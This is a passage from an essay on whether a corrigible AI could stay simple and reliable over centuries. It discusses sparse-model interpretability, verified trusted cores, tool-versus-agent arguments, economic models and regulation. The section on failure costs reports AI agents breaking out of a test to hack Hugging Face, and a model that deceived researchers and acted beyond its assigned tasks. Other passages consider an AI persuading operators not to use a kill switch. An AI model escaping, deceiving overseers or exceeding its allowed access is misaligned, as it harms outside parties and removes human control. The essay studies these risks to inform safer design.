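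A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The models also became hard to interpret when the researchers went beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and DeepSeek R1 has roughly ten thousand times as many. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists the size limit as an open challenge. The extra computation is itself a problem for a lasting machine, because simpler insides would require many more chips and much more power.

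In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people could understand single weights. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another AI write a short rule for when that weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule explained at least three quarters of the effect and kept working on new text. In two sparse models, 15 per cent and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. The sparse models did much better, but at least 85 per cent of their nonzero weights still had no reliable short explanation.

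*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many connections there are. Its small model writes children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block can be active at once. When the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons account for nearly all of the prediction. An AI given a short description of a neuron was right 87 per cent of the time when predicting whether that neuron would respond to new text, compared with about 60 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model of equal ability and 50 per cent for guessing.

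They then trained an ordinary, denser block to do the same work as the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed together the jobs of about 150 sparse neurons. A network with fewer parts can therefore be much harder to understand, because each part does more. Minimising only the number of neurons would make the AI less inspectable, so inside an AI, the rule of few moving parts is better read as few connections and one job per part.

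Some researchers think ordinary models are less tangled than this suggests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by the company Goodfire, which switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one kind of model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Goodfire also reports that most neurons have one describable role. The post cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

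The laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that they had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey adds that the need for these tools is growing, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing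 it down.

### A small core that people can trust

Computer security has a compromise for systems too complicated to understand completely, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in a 1975 paper on protecting information in shared computers. Their first principle, "economy of mechanism", was to keep the design "as simple and small as possible". Most programming mistakes are noticed because something stops working, but a mistake that lets one user read another's files may never be noticed in normal use. Engineers have to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

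Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle only to the protection mechanism, so the rest of the computer could be as complicated as its users liked. Complete mediation, another of their principles, requires every attempt to use a protected file to go through that mechanism. By the series law, adding a million lines of code elsewhere then doesn't make the protection less reliable, because it doesn't depend on them.

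The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, while the seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C because its designers moved almost everything else outside it. In 2009, an Australian team finished a computer-checked proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow.

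Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the work on the proof found another 144. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort. A core like this is therefore easiest to maintain if it rarely changes.

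In a later American military research programme, engineers used seL4 in an uncrewed helicopter. They gave professional hackers full control of one of the ordinary computer systems on board, and the hackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

The original proof assumed that the compiler that turns C into machine code, about 600 lines written in a lower-level language, the start-up code, and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiler's output on some processors, but it still depends on the hardware working correctly. In 2014 other researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can change the data in the next row. A program could use this to alter memory it had no permission to change, even if the kernel contained no mistakes. If engineers replace a lasting AI's chips every few years, somebody has to check each time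 that the new ones meet the proof's assumptions.

Proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and rule out memory errors for any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs. People can accept the results without trusting Claude, because a much smaller program, which serves as a small trusted core, checks every step of each proof.

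Making proofs easier to produce does not help people decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. They think the bottleneck is now writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

The most promising properties to prove about an AI concern what it can reach. Engineers could try to prove that the AI's outputs can never change its stored weights, and that no command leaves the system unless a person has approved it with a secret key. They could do the same for a cap on computing power, as Troynikov suggested, and for a switch that cuts the electricity.

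Each of these has an exact specification, and the code that enforces it could be short. The core could also guard the earlier versions of the AI and the record of who may give it instructions. Aguirre wants such guarantees to come with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He notes that people can already prove simple properties of short programs, and hopes that AI will extend such proofs to the software around a model and eventually to the model itself.

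So far, proofs about neural networks cover only small ones. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved several properties of networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons. One property was that the network gives a particular answer whenever another aircraft is far enough away. Properties like this are easy to write as formulas because they involve quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody has a formula for honest medical advice, so even perfect proof methods could not settle whether an AI gives it.

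A trusted core also can't stop harm done through a permitted channel. If the AI recommends a slightly wrong dose and a doctor approves it, every check has worked as specified. Engineers might prove that the switch works without proving that the AI will never persuade its operators not to use it. The core can therefore give people the power to correct an AI, which is an important part of corrigibility's purpose, but it can't make the AI accept correction willingly.

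### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at Oxford, doubts that a tool AI would remain a tool. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking one for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Suppose the goal is to end malaria. A good plan uses the most effective resources available, and the AI itself may be the most effective. The best plan may then be to put the AI in charge of the campaign, which would make it an agent. This plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

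Armstrong suggests that a complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, without this being stated openly. The plan could also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would put the tool in control without anyone deciding to.

One reader replied that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to do something and then stop would not create a lasting agent. Armstrong answered that stopping the calculation does not limit what the plan does once people carry it out. Another reader correctly observed that simple tools that don't rewrite themselves, such as hammers and digital watches, have never become agents, but hammers don't produce plans. A third pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. This example is more useful because it suggests a remedy. Google Maps searches only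 routes, so none of its answers can include a change to Google Maps.

Drexler proposes something similar for broader questions, where a system can offer several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks instead of a single best plan. Its builders can also train it to predict what would happen if people took an action, without rewarding it for getting them to take that action. This would remove much of the pressure to give persuasive advice, although Drexler expects competition to favour some systems whose messages appeal to people but harm them.

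Armstrong's argument does not show that a tool would act by itself, since a plan on a screen does nothing until someone follows it. If people can see that the plan would make the AI an agent, they can refuse to follow it. A plan that conceals this outcome is more worrying, because the overseers of a superintelligence could not trace every consequence of a complicated plan.

People may be more likely to turn the tool into an agent themselves. A short program can do this by requesting the next step from the tool, carrying it out, returning the result and repeating. The same program could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. If the chance that somebody with access does this is 1 per cent each year, the chance that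 nobody has done it after 300 years is only about 5 per cent. Companies also have commercial reasons to try. A trusted core could block unapproved commands, but it would not protect a copy of the weights taken elsewhere.

### Frozen and out of date

A frozen AI goes out of date. If its training ended in 2030, its training would have included nothing about a disease that appeared in 2050. People could give it new medical papers with each question, but it would interpret them with habits it learned by 2030. After a century or two, it might understand them as poorly as a Victorian doctor would understand a paper on genetics.

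Drexler's separation of learning from use provides a partial answer. In his example of self-driving cars, the manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains new software in one place, tests it, and sends it to every car. Between updates, each car runs a fixed program and does not learn from its own trips. If the manufacturer corrects every new kind of error as soon as one car meets it, a car in a fleet of 100,000 has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the first to meet a given kind of error.

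An AI that people updated in this way would have far fewer moving parts between updates than during them. Overseers could compare the new version with the old one and restore the old one if something went wrong, which is much harder with a system that changes a little every hour. But a flaw that the tests missed would reach the whole fleet at once, as with the CrowdStrike update. Releasing a new version to a few users first would limit the damage from flaws that show up quickly.

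The overseers would also have to choose how often to update. Updating every year would mean 300 versions in 300 years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody caught, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 26 per cent. Updating every ten years would reduce that to 3 per cent at the same risk per version, but each update would then change more and probably be riskier. Different services could follow different schedules. A system that interprets new infections might need an update every month, while one that checks arithmetic might never need any.

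### Many simple services, one complex system

A collection of simple services may not be simple as a whole. A hundred services form 4,950 possible pairs, and many of those pairs would have to exchange information to run a hospital or a city. Drexler acknowledges that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects that somebody will build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

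His defence is that a single agent would be at least as complex, because it would need the same abilities to translate, plan and design, and the same ways of coordinating them, all hidden inside one system. With separate services, engineers can see, test and restrict the connections. Independent services can also check one another's work. This is a good argument for choosing services over a general agent of equal ability, but the collection still has many moving parts, and the visible connections help only if somebody studies how the services affect one another.

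Two very simple services can already go wrong together. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. After each had adjusted once, the prices had risen by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.27

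At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and the price of one copy did exceed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Each program performed a single multiplication, exactly as its owner had specified.

Engineers could reduce the number of connections by routing all messages between services through one trusted core. A hundred services would then need only 100 links, and the core could record every message. Because every service would depend on the core, it would need duplicates and very careful design. It would also need to check for patterns across many messages, which takes more code and is harder to specify than checking each message separately. A core that checked only whether each seller was allowed to change its own price would have let through every price change on the way to 23 million dollars.

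## Does competition force builders towards complexity?

Even if engineers could build an AI that only advises people, with a small trusted core around it, somebody would have to choose it over an agent that gets more done. The third step in the case against a lasting superintelligence is that competition will prevent that choice. Gwern makes this claim most fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be better than tools both at acting, because they don't wait for people, and at thinking, because the freedom to act helps them learn.

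### The cost of waiting for a person

The first part relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering by which the slowest step in a process limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up the others. Suppose that a decision takes an hour of computing and then an hour of human review. If the AI becomes s times as fast and the review takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

2 / (1 + 1/s)

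times as fast. However large s gets, the result never exceeds 2. If the review took only a tenth of the original time, the limit would be 10.

| Speed of the AI | Time per decision with review | Time per decision without review | Advantage of skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 36 seconds | 101 times |

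Dropping the reviewer therefore becomes more tempting as the AI improves. Gwern's example is firms whose programs trade shares within fractions of a second. In 2012, faulty software at one of them, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could have many people checking trades and stay profitable.

Reviewers can also start to make results worse. For some years, strong chess players working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Gwern puts the turning point at around 2007, when these teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

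Hiring more reviewers lets an organisation make more decisions at once, but it does not remove the speed limit, which applies to each decision. Reviewing fewer decisions helps more. If people check only one decision in 100, the average review time in the example falls from an hour to 36 seconds, and the limit rises from 2 to 200. But it is hard to know in advance which decision needs checking.

Human review also adds little delay when another step is slow. If a drug trial takes six years, a week of review adds about 0.3 per cent to the total time. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence over centuries, such as new medicines, better crops and rebuilt cities, has slow steps. The pressure to remove human reviewers is strongest in trading, computer security and war, where a minute's delay can mean losing.

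### Why acting might help with thinking

The second, less obvious part of Gwern's argument is that an AI that can choose its own experiments has an advantage over one that receives a fixed set of data. As an analogy, suppose that a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a researcher wants to know that temperature to within one degree. A researcher who chooses each test can find it in 10 tests by starting at 500 degrees and halving the remaining range every time, while one who has to learn from tests at random temperatures needs about 2,000.

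Gwern finds such choices at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of a question to concentrate on and how long to work on it. During training, software can select the most useful examples or even redesign the network. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that never occurred in those games.

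A test reported in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 45.3 per cent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent finds information on the web. It answered 61.6 per cent correctly when it could write code to filter its search results before reading them.

Language models are also partial evidence against Gwern's argument, because the early ones gained most of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text. More importantly, most of the choices in Gwern's examples give an AI no power over the outside world. A tool could decide which documents to read and how long to think, and still leave every decision about a patient to a doctor. So the argument is good evidence that a capable AI needs freedom in how it thinks, but much weaker evidence that it needs freedom to act on people's behalf.

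Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. That may be true of ability, but it doesn't show that the agent would be as reliable, because a machine with an extra function has more ways to fail.

Even Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, may not be a pure one. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations of it on users and keeps the versions that increase use. This could gradually turn a tool into something that pursues traffic and advertising revenue, although nobody designed it as an agent.

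### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

The American research organisation RAND has tried to put a number on the economic advantage. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers and researchers, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. The two economies produce output Y according to these formulas:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

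Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents, and ω is how many workers one agent can replace. Adding one agent per worker, each as productive as a worker, would immediately multiply output by 2^0.65, or about 1.57. Firms in Agent World can add agents by buying computers. Agents also do research, which raises A.

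Many of the model's inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing those inputs at random from wide ranges. One agent could replace between 1 and 10 workers, for example, and the number of agents that a given amount of hardware could run varied by a factor of 1,000.

The agent economy grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year and the tool economy by 2.0 per cent. The median gap was 2.6 percentage points. By 2045 the agent economy was, on average, about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. The tool economy grew slightly faster in about 2 per cent of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

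The factor of 3.6 owes a lot to a small number of runs in which growth exploded. At the median gap, the agent economy would be only about 65 per cent larger after 20 years:

(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65

Part of the result also follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls the gap "unsurprising", because the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World has no such limit. The model also assumes that a tool raises a researcher's output by at most 90 per cent. That may be reasonable for the narrow tools Sytsma has in mind, but an extremely capable adviser, like the tool AI that Karnofsky imagined, could plausibly raise it much more.

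The model assumes that people have solved alignment, so agents reliably do what people want, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. Even so, to justify choosing tools, the safety benefits over the 20 years would only have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on how much people dislike risk. Preventing a serious catastrophe could easily be worth that much.

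Sytsma models a single economy, so the result measures how tempting agents are, not what happens to a country that refuses them while its rivals adopt them. The growth figures still give a rough idea of that. If two economies start equal and one grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year, the slower one will be half the other's size after about 19 years. At the median gap, it would take about 27 years. A country that fell behind this slowly would have time to change course, but it might be too weak militarily to wait.

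### Agents in practice

The years 2025 and 2026 mostly went as Gwern predicted. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI made similar announcements. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the simple explanation that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

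Agents can spread even when they make no better decisions than people do. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may be worth using simply because it saves time and effort. It also warns that everyone can end up worse off even though each person made a sensible choice. For instance, now that job applications take little effort, many employers report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Applicants who write each letter themselves then have a smaller chance of being noticed, and employers who read every letter fall behind.

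The most striking result from a large team of agents is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. If all the agents ran the whole time, that equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. People chose the problem, moved agents to it from other problems, and used another AI to pass the most useful ideas between groups. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

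Competition directly influenced this project. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems, and within five days it had moved most of its effort to this one. A related problem about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. But the project is weaker evidence that success requires complexity, because nobody has reported how one agent with the same model and amount of computation would have done.

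The proof also needed 10,000 agents only during the search. Once a proof exists, it has no moving parts, and a small program can check it. A lasting system could therefore use very complex machinery briefly, if people switch the machinery off once it has produced something simple. The same might work for developing a vaccine or designing a bridge, but it wouldn't work for running a hospital, because that work never ends.

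### Parts that builders took out

Competition rewards capability, which does not always come from more parts. Each part of a harness costs money and slows the system down, so builders have reason to remove parts they no longer need.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of room for new text. Engineers fixed this by repeatedly clearing the text and starting a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the fix became "dead weight", in Anthropic's words. By July 2026, the company had cut more than 80 per cent of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the cut caused no measurable loss on coding tests. Some of the old instructions had contradicted one another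 or the user.

An engineer at Anthropic describes a more careful experiment. A single agent using Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. Three agents, one to plan, one to build and one to test, produced a game that people could play, but cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer then tried to simplify the system drastically, could not match the earlier results, and switched to removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and with it the builder no longer needed its work divided into short stages. The planner was still useful because the builder attempted too little without it, but the tester was useful only for jobs near the limit of what the model could do.

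The engineer concluded that the range of useful harnesses moves but "doesn't shrink as models improve". Builders remove parts that a better model has made unnecessary, then attempt harder work that needs new parts. While Anthropic was cutting Claude Code's instructions, it was also adding tools, automatic memory and files of specialised guidance that the agent can load when needed.

Other builders report large gains from adding parts. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, from 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. Its harness used mostly basic tools, such as searching and editing files, so a few well-chosen parts may be enough. Builders also add parts in response to failures. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) advises engineers to respond to each mistake by building something that prevents the agent from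 repeating it. After several decades, such a harness could contain thousands of old fixes, and nobody might remember which ones still mattered.

The pressure to add complexity is strongest at the edge of what AI can do. Someone who wanted the same job done every year could use a simpler harness with each new model. An AI built to last that stayed a few years behind the best systems might have far fewer moving parts, although much of the complexity would have moved into its weights, where people can't easily inspect it.

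### What failure costs a builder

Customers also want systems that work, and a serious failure can harm a builder more than a delay would. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, the journalist Seetharaman reported. In August it slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

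In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been expected to work much better without human help. But in tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up capability for reliability, at least briefly.

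Making an AI safer often means adding parts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. OpenAI also put monitoring software around the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

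A company's restraint also depends on its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). Rules that bind every company can remove this excuse, and aviation has had such rules for decades. Regulators want each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. In a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once in 33 years.

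Competition can still add complexity to machines that regulators must certify. To compete quickly with a more efficient Airbus aircraft, Boeing decided around 2011 to fit larger engines to its existing 737. The new engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added software to compensate, partly so that pilots would need little retraining. The software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. Competition led Boeing to add software that a slower redesign might have made unnecessary.

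Nuclear regulators can stop a plant from opening or order it to shut down. This makes mistakes extremely expensive for the owner and gives reactor designers a reason to prefer passive cooling, which is easier to defend to a regulator. AI companies face much looser rules. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit a Californian law and a European code of practice. Neither the law nor the code sets a maximum failure rate for an AI the way aviation rules do for an aircraft.

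Courts can make companies pay for harm, but only up to what they own. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage would pay at most 1 per cent of the loss. Some laws limit liability further. Since 1994, an American law has blocked most lawsuits against the makers of small planes over accidents more than 18 years after delivery.

### Rewards that stop after a few years

Few of these pressures reward anyone for reliability over centuries. The RAND study values future output with a discount rate of 8 per cent, which means that $108 next year counts the same as $100 now. At that rate, preventing a loss of $1 trillion in 300 years' time is worth

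$1,000,000,000,000 / 1.08³⁰⁰ ≈ $94

today. With a rate of 2 per cent it would be worth about $2.6 billion. The choice of rate therefore decides almost everything, and businesses usually choose one much closer to 8 per cent than to 2.

Short-term buyers can still pay for long service without meaning to. If hospitals insist on an AI with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each year, and that risk stays constant, the AI also has at least a 97 per cent chance of going 300 years without one. Similarly, a customer who pays for an AI that follows this week's instructions is also paying for some of what a corrigible system needs.

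Customers are unlikely to pay for protection against failures that build up too slowly to notice. An AI's aims might drift a little with each update, or the last people who could run a hospital without it might retire. Neither would show in this year's accident figures. The company that saved money by ignoring the problem might no longer exist by the time the harm was obvious.

Some regulators look much further ahead. For a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US government set radiation exposure limits that apply for up to a million years. It could do this because the repository had one purpose and the harm was easy to define. The government abandoned work on the site around 2010 after long political opposition, so a long-term safety rule may not be enough to keep a project going for thirty years.

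### If the race were over

If no rival could take advantage of a delay, builders could accept a slower and simpler AI. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on this reasoning when it describes a hypothetical institution strong enough to give up growth. The history of monopolies suggests that only some builders would choose reliability.

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and it kept other firms' equipment off its network until regulators ordered it to stop in 1968. It rented telephones to its customers and paid for repairs, so it built telephones that lasted for decades. Its first large electronic exchange, which opened in 1965, was meant to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. The company pursued that target by duplicating important parts and repairing them quickly, so the lack of competition led to reliability more than to simplicity.

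The leading makers of light bulbs did the opposite. In 1924 they formed the Phoebus cartel, which agreed that household bulbs should last 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer. Shorter-lived bulbs do give more light for the same electricity, but the makers also earned money from every replacement. Like the cartel, AT&T was largely free of competition, but it had to pay when its own equipment broke. A dominant institution would probably build a lasting AI only if the people in charge expected to suffer from its failures.

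Competition could also end through an agreement between rivals. OpenAI says it will argue for compatible international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". An agreement that collapses when any member breaks it is a series system. Suppose that 10 countries sign, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it lasts 300 years is

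0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Raising this to 90 per cent would require each country's yearly chance of breaking the agreement to be about 1 in 28,000, which no government could promise. So the agreement, like a machine, would need inspection and repair to last.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how an international agreement can work. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. By contrast, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

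An agreement on AI would have some features of each case. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and cooling, and few companies make the most advanced chips, as Aguirre points out. But a stolen copy of an AI's weights fits on a few disks. Better methods would also make a fixed limit on computing power less effective. If the computation needed for a forbidden system halved every two years, it would fall to about a millionth of the original in 40 years. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, possibly until it covered ordinary computers, or restrict research into better methods.

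An institution that came to dominate by winning the race would probably have won with the most capable agents it could build, so it would start out depending on the kind of complex system it should replace. Its leaders would have to trust that system to help design a simpler successor, or do much of the work without it. An agreement made before anyone wins would avoid this, but countries would have to sign it while each still hoped to come first.

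The institution might also face competition from within. Ministries would compete for budgets and officials for promotion, and a department that let its AI act without review would get more done than one that didn't. People would also still want cures for diseases and protection from disasters, so they would keep asking for more capability even if no rival forced them to.

Ending competition could also be far more dangerous than a complicated machine. Rulers have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Rulers with a reliable and corrigible superintelligence would need hardly anyone. If the AI accepted correction only from them, its reliability would make bad rule last longer. Formation Research wants to prevent this danger with limited lifespans.

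Competition also lets people compare systems. When several companies offer medical AIs, a doctor can ask a second one and notice if the answers differ. If the world had only one system, a mistake in its design would affect everyone at once, and people would have no independent system to check it against. An agreement could avoid this by allowing several separately built systems while limiting how capable each may be, though each extra system would give inspectors more to watch.
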